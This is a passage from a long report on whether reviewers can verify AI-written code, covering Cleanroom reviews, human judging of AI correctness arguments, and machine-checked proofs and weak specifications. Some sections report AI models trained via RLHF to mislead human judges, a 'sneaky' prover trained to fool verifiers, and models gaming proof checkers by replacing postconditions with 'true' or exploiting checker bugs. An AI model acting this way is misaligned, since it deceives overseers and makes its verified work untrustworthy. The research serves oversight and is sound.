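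A limit on conditions could encourage the wrong kind of simplicity. Verifying Linger's odd-and-even loop means answering three questions, but "x := x mod 2", which sets x to its remainder after division by 2, does the same job in one obvious step. An AI system could also reduce the number of questions by moving decisions into a large table or a library call, but each remaining question would be harder to answer, and the faults might be in the table or the library. Simple code can also be too slow or fail when several processes share data, and the usual conditions don't cover either problem.

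**Reviewers could check only the high-level intended functions.** They would check whether the main parts of the system, as described, add up to what the customer asked for, and leave it to tests or software to check that the code matches the descriptions. If every 50 lines of code had one intended function, Bun would have about 10,700 of them. A team of four that spent a minute together on each would need about 710 staff hours. Reviewers would then spend their time on the specification, where their judgement matters most.

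Reviewers who read only the descriptions can't tell whether the code does what they say. One part of Bun stores filenames and returns a reference to each. Claude left a temporary value in the Rust version, which cut the number of long filenames it could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. "Store the filename and return a reference to it" describes both versions, so reviewers who read only that sentence would miss the error.

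### Attempts with coding models

The nearest published attempt to use intended functions with AI seems to be Verifiable Literate Programming, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in July 2026. According to Vaughan (2026), people check that the documentation describes what they want the code to do. Software flags lines of code that may not fit the documentation, and formal checks then compare the code with the version people have approved.

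With this method, the share of tasks that a model's first program solved rose from 28.7–73.2 per cent to 65.4–93.5 per cent. This gives some support to the idea that people should check statements of intent before anyone relies on the code. But it doesn't show that the method would leave few faults in a large system, and software does much of the checking that a Cleanroom team did aloud.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of Cleanroom itself on AI-written code. A small one would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask a model for a few thousand lines of code annotated with their intended functions, plant some faults, and have several people check every correctness condition separately before they meet. They could then measure how many seconds each condition actually takes and how often all the reviewers miss the same fault.

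## Whether people can judge correctness arguments written by AI

An AI system that writes code can also write an argument that the code is correct. Reviewers might get through the argument faster than the code alone, because they can check whether each step follows from the code and the earlier steps instead of working out what a loop does for every permitted input.

A correctness argument written by AI helps only if reviewers can find a flaw in it when the code is wrong. It must also describe the code the team will deliver, rather than an earlier version or the code someone meant to write.

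### A fluent answer to the exit question

Suppose an AI system writes this loop for a whole number a of at least 0 and a whole number b above 0:

```
[set a to the remainder of a divided by b]
while a > b
    a := a - b
```

It also answers the three loop questions. The loop ends because a gets smaller on every pass. The loop body is correct because subtracting b doesn't change the remainder. On the exit question, it writes that b no longer fits into a when the loop stops, so what is left must be the remainder.

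The first two answers are right, but the third is wrong. If a starts at 12 and b is 4, the loop reduces a to 8 and then to 4, where it stops because 4 isn't greater than 4. But 4 still fits into 4 once, so the remainder should be 0.

Anyone who lists the values of a that stop the loop will soon try a = b, but someone who asks only whether the answer sounds right will probably accept it, because it describes division well. The answer would be true if the test were a ≥ b, and the AI system might have written it for that version and then changed the test.

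A false argument can have so many steps that reviewers who know the conclusion is wrong still can't say which step fails. Researchers who study debates between AI systems call this an obfuscated argument, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) mentions a debate protocol meant to reduce the problem. A mistake is hard to hide in an answer to one of Cleanroom's questions, except where a structure joins two large subsystems and the argument relies on long descriptions of both.

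### Two experiments from 2024

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to spot in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text. Each answer came with an argument for it. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

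| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of careful human judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, rewarded by a model of general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models better at the tasks themselves. Afterwards, the question-answering model defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so the students relied more on tests, but its wrong programs could pass all of them.

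People saw arguments when judging answers but not when judging programs, so the programming result applies only to code without explanation. Wen and colleagues also used small, now old models. But when they rewarded the models for being correct, people accepted far fewer wrong outputs. This suggests that people had accepted wrong outputs because the models were rewarded for whatever passed a weak check.

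Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a model to write solutions that people could check. They worked at OpenAI and used school arithmetic problems with known answers. They define checkability by two requirements:

- **Completeness:** the system produces correct solutions, and the checker accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the checker rejects every wrong solution, even from a system of the same kind trained to fool it.

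A review team needs both, since a team that rejected everything would be perfectly sound and of no use.

Kirchner and colleagues first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate. The researchers then trained two models in turn. A small "verifier" learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A larger "prover" earned rewards when the verifier accepted its solutions, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. In each round, the verifier also trained on solutions from earlier rounds.

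People judged the helpful solutions more accurately as the rounds went on, although only the small model had taken part in the training. But the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a trade-off that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". People also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but the researchers warn that this part of the study may have been flawed. The method worked poorly when the verifier was very small or as large as the prover.

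Checking school arithmetic is very different from verifying a concurrent server, and a team would spend more than 45 seconds on a difficult loop. Still, the experiment shows that developers can train AI to write arguments that people find easier to check, at least when the developers already know the right answers.

### Experiments with code

The closest recent comparison to a Cleanroom review is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, each saw up to ten short functions. Each function had an AI-written postcondition, a statement that should be true of the result whenever the function runs. The programmers assumed that the function was correct and judged whether the postcondition described it. Cleanroom reviewers make much the same comparison, but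 they trust the intended function and question the code.

The programmers accepted 73.9 per cent of the correct postconditions but rejected only 49.0 per cent of the wrong ones. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and more experienced programmers did no better.

If five reviewers judged independently at these rates, all five would accept a wrong statement about 3 per cent of the time (0.51⁵) and a correct one 22 per cent of the time (0.739⁵). Under a unanimity rule, the team would have to discuss most of the correct statements too, and work out which objections were sound.

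Some cases were also much harder than average. One function returned the items that two lists had in common, sorted and without repeats. The wrong postcondition kept repeats from the first list, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw it rejected it. At that rate, five independent reviewers would all miss it 59 per cent of the time.

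Most of the time, the programmers also saw a comment explaining the postcondition in English. Comments didn't improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact, and people took longer when they had one. Accuracy was 54.3 per cent with comments that left out part of what the postcondition required, compared with 62.7 per cent with no comment. Kaufman and colleagues treat that difference as anecdotal, but confidence was clearly higher with the incomplete comments, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99.

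These comments only restated what a postcondition meant, so the experiment didn't test whether people can judge arguments that it was correct. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this for arguments about code. The postconditions and comments also came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to see.

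In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while judging postconditions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they thought one was wrong, they worked through an input that broke it, usually to confirm a suspicion. A Cleanroom team could have reviewers look for such an input before they read the AI system's argument.

Other studies of code measured how explanations affect behaviour or trust. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, found that AI-written comments affected how closely 173 programmers followed AI-generated JavaScript, regardless of their expertise. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports that engineers trusted an AI reviewer more when it gave fuller explanations, but it didn't test whether they could spot bad recommendations.

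In a survey described in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers said they relied less on trust and explanations when AI had written a change. Some said they would reject the change until a person explained it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that among scientists who program, 52.8 per cent said they checked AI-written code by running it, 19.4 per cent by reading it, and only 2.8 per cent by asking the AI tool to explain it.

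### Whether the argument matches the code

AI coding agents already describe their changes in pull requests. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examines cases where the description does not match the code.

AI agents' descriptions of their code changes seem to match the changes fairly well on average. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by AI agents with 6,618 by people. It scored how close in meaning each pull request's description was to the messages on its individual edits. Agents averaged 0.86 and people 0.88. For the messages on single edits, agents scored slightly higher than people (0.72 against 0.68). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also finds that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with their edits.

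Scores like these can show that a description is about the right subject, but not that it is true. A sentence saying that the loop stops when a is less than b would probably score about the same whether the loop's condition was "a > b" or "a ≥ b", although it is true only for "a ≥ b".

Cleanroom teams had to verify every correction. An AI agent may revise the code many times in an hour, so a team would need to tie each argument to one fixed version and discard the argument after any change that affects it. If each step also listed the lines it depends on, a reviewer could compare the exit argument with the actual test and would be more likely to notice the missing equals sign.

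### Experiments with other tasks

Supporters of written arguments expect them to focus reviewers' attention and expose assumptions. In the remainder example, reviewers can check the specific claim that b no longer fits into a. Critics expect persuasive arguments to make reviewers accept more wrong answers. Both effects could occur in the same review, so an experiment has to measure reviewers' judgments of right answers separately from their judgments of wrong ones.

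*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people could judge AI answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school and understood the basics but couldn't solve most of the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

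| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All judgements correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

A reasoning trace is the text a model generates before its answer. Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4, so people judged slightly better overall. Traces didn't raise acceptance of wrong answers. Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of 4 or even 7 points could easily be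 chance.

The participants rated one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written those arguments after the AI had answered. Reviewers may therefore be wrong about whether an explanation helped them.

Explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for those who also saw its explanation. The AI alone scored 60 per cent, so people who saw explanations must have corrected some of its mistakes, but they recovered from only 47.5 per cent of its wrong answers.

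The difference may be that an LSAT question contains nearly everything a reader needs to check the reasoning, whereas Palod's participants often lacked the necessary scientific knowledge. A correctness condition is more like the LSAT question if the intended functions are complete and the reviewers know the programming language. This similarity is a reason for some optimism about code, but it does not replace testing.

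More persuasive writing doesn't seem to help people judge whether an AI is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI system's predictions without making their decisions more accurate.

Showing people arguments for both sides has worked better, though results vary. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that a debate between two AI systems improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 per cent, while a single AI adviser reduced it by 1.3 per cent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that arguments for both answers helped only when the AI's own guess was wrong, and gave no overall advantage.

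A Cleanroom team could try this by asking a second AI system to argue that the answer to each condition is no. For the remainder loop, it would only have to suggest 12 and 4. If the code is correct, the second system might raise false objections, which would take time to dismiss.

### Mathematical proofs and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians have already judged large numbers of AI-written arguments. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collected more than 5,000 AI-written proofs, of which human evaluators judged 43 per cent correct. The human judges were 90.4 per cent accurate, about the same as the best AI judge, GPT-5, at 89.3 per cent. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) found that a correct final answer was weak evidence of a valid proof. By analogy, a program that passes its tests may still come with an invalid correctness argument.

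AI judges can also be too lenient. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, found that AI judges accepted circular reasoning and unstated assumptions that human experts marked down. One proof assumed, without stating it, that a network was connected. Code reviewers face the same kind of omission when a correctness argument ignores the limits of 32-bit numbers.

Research mathematics is harder to judge. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford helped run First Proof, a test of AI systems on ten research problems. He said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that checking the results was difficult partly because the systems made mistakes that no human who understood the terms would make. An expert's sense of where errors usually occur may therefore help less when an AI wrote the proof. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof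 submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

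OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

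The error spread because two manuscripts relied on a false result. In a Cleanroom review, a wrong intended function can spread errors in the same way.

Outside mathematicians don't seem to have publicly confirmed any particular result yet. The independent advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

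Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts don't give an error rate, because few of the manuscripts can have been read thoroughly by outsiders. Some may be too badly written for that. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes an expert who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

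An unintelligible proof is less dangerous than a persuasive false one, because a careful reader won't accept it. A Cleanroom team could send back an argument it couldn't follow, but then the AI system would have saved the reviewers no time, and the result might still be correct.

OpenAI had been more cautious with an earlier set of results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said that OpenAI staff had helped formalise the proofs in Lean and that the company took responsibility for their correctness. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first this time too.

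### The author's part in the review

A Cleanroom author reviewed the program with colleagues who also wanted it to be correct, since the developers would have to repair whatever failed in testing. The author therefore had good reason to admit doubts, such as "I'm not sure what happens when a equals b." The author could also learn from an objection and avoid the same mistake in the next increment.

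Human authors weren't always so candid, but the reviewers worked with the same few people for months and could learn whose reasoning to check more carefully.

An AI system can answer reviewers' questions for as long as they like, without tiring as a programmer would. But each answer gives reviewers more fluent text to check, and the system won't have to spend an evening fixing the program if it fails in testing, as a programmer might. What the system writes also depends heavily on its training. If developers reward it whenever reviewers approve, its arguments may become better at winning approval, as Wen and colleagues found with answers to questions.

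Kirchner and colleagues' method is closer to the Cleanroom author's situation, because it rewards the helpful prover for solutions that are both correct and convincing to a weaker checker. They also suggest training AI critics on the sneaky prover's flawed solutions. A Cleanroom team could train its reviewers on similar material, since they would otherwise see very few false arguments in code that is mostly correct.

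## Machine-checked proofs and the specifications people still have to read

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the definitions of the programming language, so fluent writing does not affect the result. The checker would reject the AI system's false answer to the exit question in the remainder example.

When an AI system writes both the code and the proof, a proof checker can check the proof so that people don't have to follow the reasoning. In Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for Rust, the author states what each function requires of its input and ensures about its output. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the code meets these conditions, usually with hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, the author builds a complete proof, and a core program called the kernel checks it. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues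 (2026) point out in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, whereas Verus gives only the solver's result.

Cleanroom reviewers had to read the intended function of every control structure. With a proof checker, the descriptions of inner parts are steps in the proof that people can leave to the machine. People still have to read the specification of the whole program and the assumptions behind the proof, such as those about libraries and the operating system. They also need to know that the code they deliver is the code in the proof.

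In 1987 Mills and colleagues wrote that "perhaps one day automatic verification of software will be practical", but saw no need to wait for it. They thought verifying by hand was worthwhile because programmers who did it described their programs to one another more precisely and wrote simpler ones. A proof checker gives far more assurance that the reasoning is correct, but it may weaken these habits. If an AI system can prove complicated code correct, the team has less reason to simplify it and may end up with code that nobody understands.

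### A specification for sorting

Suppose a team wants a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order:

```
for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]
```

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification. An empty list has no two elements to compare, so nothing in it is out of order. The proof is trivial, and a checker would correctly accept it.

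The team might add that the output must contain the same values as the input. That still isn't enough if it means only that every value in one list appears in the other. The table shows which outputs each version of the specification allows for the input [3, 1, 3].

| Output | Ordered | Ordered, with the same values | Ordered, with each value the same number of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
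| [1, 3] | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| [1, 3, 3] | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The version in the last column requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, so for any given input, only one ordered list of whole numbers can satisfy it.

The specification doesn't limit the running time, though. A program could try every arrangement of the list until it found one in ascending order. Twenty different numbers have 20! arrangements, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. The specification also lets the program use any amount of memory and alter the original list. If the team later sorts customer records by surname, two customers called Smith could come out in either order, which matters if the list was already sorted by first name.

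A specification can also be too weak because it covers too few inputs. If it applies only to lists with at most one item, a program that returns the list unchanged is correct. If it requires an impossible input, such as a list with a negative length, every program meets it. Reviewers therefore have to read what a function requires as carefully as what it ensures.

Proof is still useful, even for very widely used routines. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the team behind KeY, a verification tool, found a bug in the sorting algorithms of both Python and Java.

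### How well AI systems write verified code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often AI models could write code and a proof from a formal specification, a task it calls "vericoding". The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications (3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean). Each model had five attempts at a task, or ten for one especially hard set, and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The rates below cover the tasks that passed quality checks, leaving out about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications.

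| Language | Tasks tested | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dafny | about 2,300 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | about 2,200 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | about 2,400 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

People often quote the figures in the last column, but a team using only one model would have done noticeably worse. The languages also differ in more than model quality. Dafny, for example, uses idealised numbers, while a Verus proof must account for the limits of the computer's integers.

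Many of the specifications were AI translations from another language. A second model compared each translation with its source, and the researchers read a random sample. They also read five successful solutions for each language and source. About 9 per cent of these had a specification that was too weak, and another 15 per cent had one that was poorly translated. So roughly a quarter of the successes in this small sample were valid proofs of something other than what people had intended.

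Models at first scored much lower on harder problems. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,006 programming-competition problems with Verus specifications. GPT-5.5, the best of ten models, wrote correct code from a description for 97.5 per cent of them on its first attempt. It wrote a correct specification for 57.2 per cent and a proof for 13.8 per cent, and produced all three together for only 6.8 per cent.

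Five months later, in October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every problem in the benchmark. They work for Asymptotic, which makes the verifier they used, so they have an interest in the result. The version of the benchmark they used had 1,007 problems, and their tool translated the Rust code and its specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems. Three copies of Claude proved them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each.

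Claude's result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 13.8 per cent, because Claude could submit up to 40 versions of a proof and see the errors. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also gave Claude the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Claude may have seen the published Verus proofs during training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed for it to copy.

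Cheaper models seem to be catching up quickly. In a trial on ten of the theorems, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, proved at least eight at every setting, while the older Haiku 4.5 proved none.

Results were similar on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small problems in Lean. The best systems in its original evaluation completed one problem from start to finish. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, completed up to 59 with newer models and more time, and found that faulty specifications accounted for most of the remaining failures. On the 78 problems with no known faults, the best system wrote a program and proved it correct 92.3 per cent of the time. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes another system for Lean that verified heapsort, a standard sorting algorithm.

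These are nearly all short, self-contained exercises, and in most of the trials people supplied the specification. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how far their result applies to customers' software, where someone must write the specifications from scratch.

A high verification rate may mean very little if the specifications are weak or missing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method for writing Python programs by way of Dafny. The checker accepted 99.1 per cent of 1,640 programs, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted ones had no postcondition, a statement of what the result should be. Dafny had checked other things, such as whether the programs would stop, and the method relied on tests for the rest.

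Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least 0. The program can therefore return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and still pass verification. Some of the failures could have had other causes, such as faults in the tests.

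### Failures outside the proof

Verified software can fail even when its proof is valid, because the specification may be wrong, an assumption may be false, or part of the program may have no proof. A faulty checker could also accept an invalid proof.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Over more than eight months they found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three in verification tools, and 11 in the "shim layer", which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, although they searched specifically for protocol bugs, which are common in unverified systems.

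Most of these bugs were in code that no proof covered, although *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) describes them as bugs in the "formal specifications and proofs". The paper more fairly notes that the three projects didn't report finding any mistakes in the original protocols. They showed that people could implement those protocols correctly, but not that proof catches errors experts had missed.

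**Wrong specifications.** IronFleet's specification didn't guarantee that a request would take effect exactly once. If the network duplicated a deposit request, for example, a server could make the deposit twice without violating the specification.

The faults in CLEVER were more basic. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of its 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In 15 problems, the specification joined two conditions with "and" where it needed "if … then". Suppose a specification should say "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest number". If it instead says "the list isn't empty and the result is its largest number", no program can meet it for an empty list. Another 12 had mistakes in the order of logical operations, and 21 were based on a misreading of the description.

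The proofs for Chapar and Verdi were correct about the verified code, but they relied on assumptions that didn't hold when the code ran. Chapar's algorithms needed a reliable network, but its servers communicated in a way that could lose or repeat messages. When an old update arrived twice, a server applied it again and overwrote newer data. Verdi's server was written to receive a client's whole request in one read, and it crashed when only part of the request arrived.

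People also have to trust the translation of code into or out of the proof language. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean (2026) describes SampCert, software that Amazon's cloud business uses to protect privacy by adding random noise to data. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof, but a separate tool converts the Lean code into the program that runs. If that tool has a fault, what was proved may not hold for the running program. Serbanuta and colleagues translated in the other direction, from Rust into Lean. They ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the results always matched those of the original code. This is good evidence that those 105 were translated correctly, but the other 902 translations were not tested.

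**Unverified code and the runtime.** Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved in Lean that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes an April 2026 test in which Claude fuzzed the program, running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified.

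After more than 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory faults in lean-zip's verified code, but it had found that a 156-byte file could crash the unverified archive reader. The file listed an enormous data size, and the program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure. The same kind of file exposed a more serious fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. The runtime could reserve about 23 bytes of memory and then write far more data than would fit. All proofs about running Lean programs depend on the runtime working correctly, so this fault affected much more than lean-zip.

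The test is encouraging evidence of memory safety, but this kind of fuzzing mainly finds crashes and memory faults. It could easily miss a program that gave a wrong answer without crashing.

**Faulty checkers.** Two of the three tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found could make IronFleet's verification system pass incorrect programs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in Lean that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. 0dev's *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug* reports that a false AI-assisted proof exposed a fault in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers have corrected both bugs.

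Such bugs are rare, but AI makes them more worrying. A person who writes a proof usually believes the theorem and would be suspicious if a strange shortcut worked. An AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof may stumble on a bug and use it. Simpler forms of cheating are already familiar. Bursuc and colleagues had to block commands that make a checker assume what it should prove, and stop models from replacing a postcondition with "true". Serbanuta and colleagues required the theorem to stay byte-for-byte identical, allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecked every accepted proof in a clean copy. A team could also check important proofs with a second, separately written checker.

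### How to check a specification

People often check a specification against examples of correct results. This can show that the specification is too strict, but not that it is too weak. For example, a sorting specification that requires only ordered output allows every correct result, so correct examples can't reveal that it also allows wrong ones. Checking it against a wrong result can, since it accepts an empty list as the answer for [3, 1, 3].

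Xie and colleagues did this on a large scale. They wanted each specification to be sound, meaning that every correct program satisfies it, and complete, meaning that only correct programs satisfy it. They altered working programs and their outputs to produce a median of 2,610 wrong answers per problem. They then turned 85 per cent of the postconditions into programs that could check whether an answer was allowed.

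Running these found 60 postconditions that allowed wrong answers, about 7 per cent of those that could be tested, even though experts had already reviewed the specifications for this weakness. One problem asked for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number was missing. The specification also allowed −9 and −8. An error like this is easy to miss in a page of conditions until someone writes out the wrong answer.

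Testing couldn't handle specifications that make claims about infinitely many values, and it misses any requirement that none of the wrong answers violates. Serbanuta and colleagues had the same difficulty when they restated the benchmark's specifications for their own tool. They tested 658 of the 1,007 and relied on an AI agent to review the rest. But for 178 of these, the agent seems to have reviewed only a sample of 40, so 138 were probably neither tested nor reviewed. They found no mistakes in the specifications they checked.

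To find faults in a specification, someone who hasn't seen it can write a second one from the same description, and a checker can then compare the two. Sosso and colleagues had AI models do this for CLEVER, and it exposed most of the faulty specifications. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of them, because a program can often meet a specification that is too weak.

The comparison worked well partly because people and AI systems made different mistakes. The human authors' mistakes were mostly in Lean notation, while Claude was more likely to leave out a requirement. Separately written programs have had overlapping failures, which suggests that two people with the same training might catch fewer of each other's mistakes.

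A second version doesn't help if both authors misunderstand the same sentence. It can also raise false alarms. For 13 of the CLEVER problems, the description had more than one reasonable reading, and the two specifications disagreed without either being clearly wrong. The team can then ask the customer which reading is right before anyone writes the program. A checker will also report that two specifications are equivalent if no program can meet either of them. To rule this out, the team should confirm that at least one program meets each.

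Fonseca and colleagues recommend proving properties that should follow from a specification, and verifying a small application that depends on it. For the sorting routine, a team could try to prove that the output is always as long as the input. The proof would fail for both of the weaker versions in the table, revealing the missing requirement before anyone wrote a sorting program. The method takes little effort if an AI system writes the proofs, but people still have to think of the right properties.

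A team can't use any of these methods to find out whether two customers called Smith should stay in their original order. Someone who works with the records could answer at once, but probably couldn't read Lean. Even programmers aren't good at reading formal conditions. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, they rejected only 49 per cent of the wrong ones.

Showing experts what a specification allows would probably work better. An AI system could look for an input with two different permitted outputs and ask the expert whether both are acceptable. With the first sorting specification, the expert would see an empty list next to [1, 3, 3] and object. With customer records, the expert would see the two Smiths in both orders. Experts would judge results instead of formulas, although someone would still have to turn their answers into a better specification. If a specification allows only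 one output for an input, and that output is wrong, this search can't find the mistake.

### When the specification is shorter than the program

Reviewing only the specification saves people a lot of work if the specification is short. A specification for sorting needs two conditions, however fast and complicated the program is. The main theorem about lean-zip is shorter still: for any data under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. Specifications tend to be short when the result is simple to describe but hard to compute efficiently.

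A short specification may also leave out a lot. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy lean-zip's theorem, because it doesn't require compressed data to be smaller or to be readable by other programs. The project's other proofs cover more of the compression format, but a reviewer has to read those too.

Fonseca and colleagues studied distributed systems of between 20,000 and 54,000 lines each. All 16 bugs they found were in the specifications, shim layers and supporting tools, which typically totaled only a few hundred lines. A Cleanroom team could review that much in a day or two at Stavely's pace.

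Other specifications are nearly as long as the code, or longer. One VeriContest problem asks for the digits of a number in reverse order, or 0 if the result is too large for a 32-bit integer. Its formal specification defines a function that repeatedly takes off the last digit and appends it to the result, just as the program does. Reviewers of that specification are more or less reading the program again, so a mistake that looks natural in the program will look natural there too. They might do better to check it with examples, such as 120, which should give 21.

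Tax, insurance and payroll software follows rules that consist largely of special cases someone decided on. The specification has to include each case because nothing else determines the right answer. A proof checker can establish that the code follows the rules, but people still have to read all of them.

COBOL/SF had about four times as much specification text as design text. Its main requirement, that the restructured program do the same as the original, was short in principle, but stating it formally requires a definition of what every COBOL program does. That definition would be very long, although other projects could reuse it. Some of the specification text may also have described the product's internal parts. Reviewers in the 1980s had to read those descriptions to verify the code, while a team with a proof checker could leave them to the machine. Mills and colleagues don't say how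 the text was divided, so we can't tell how much reading a checker would have saved.
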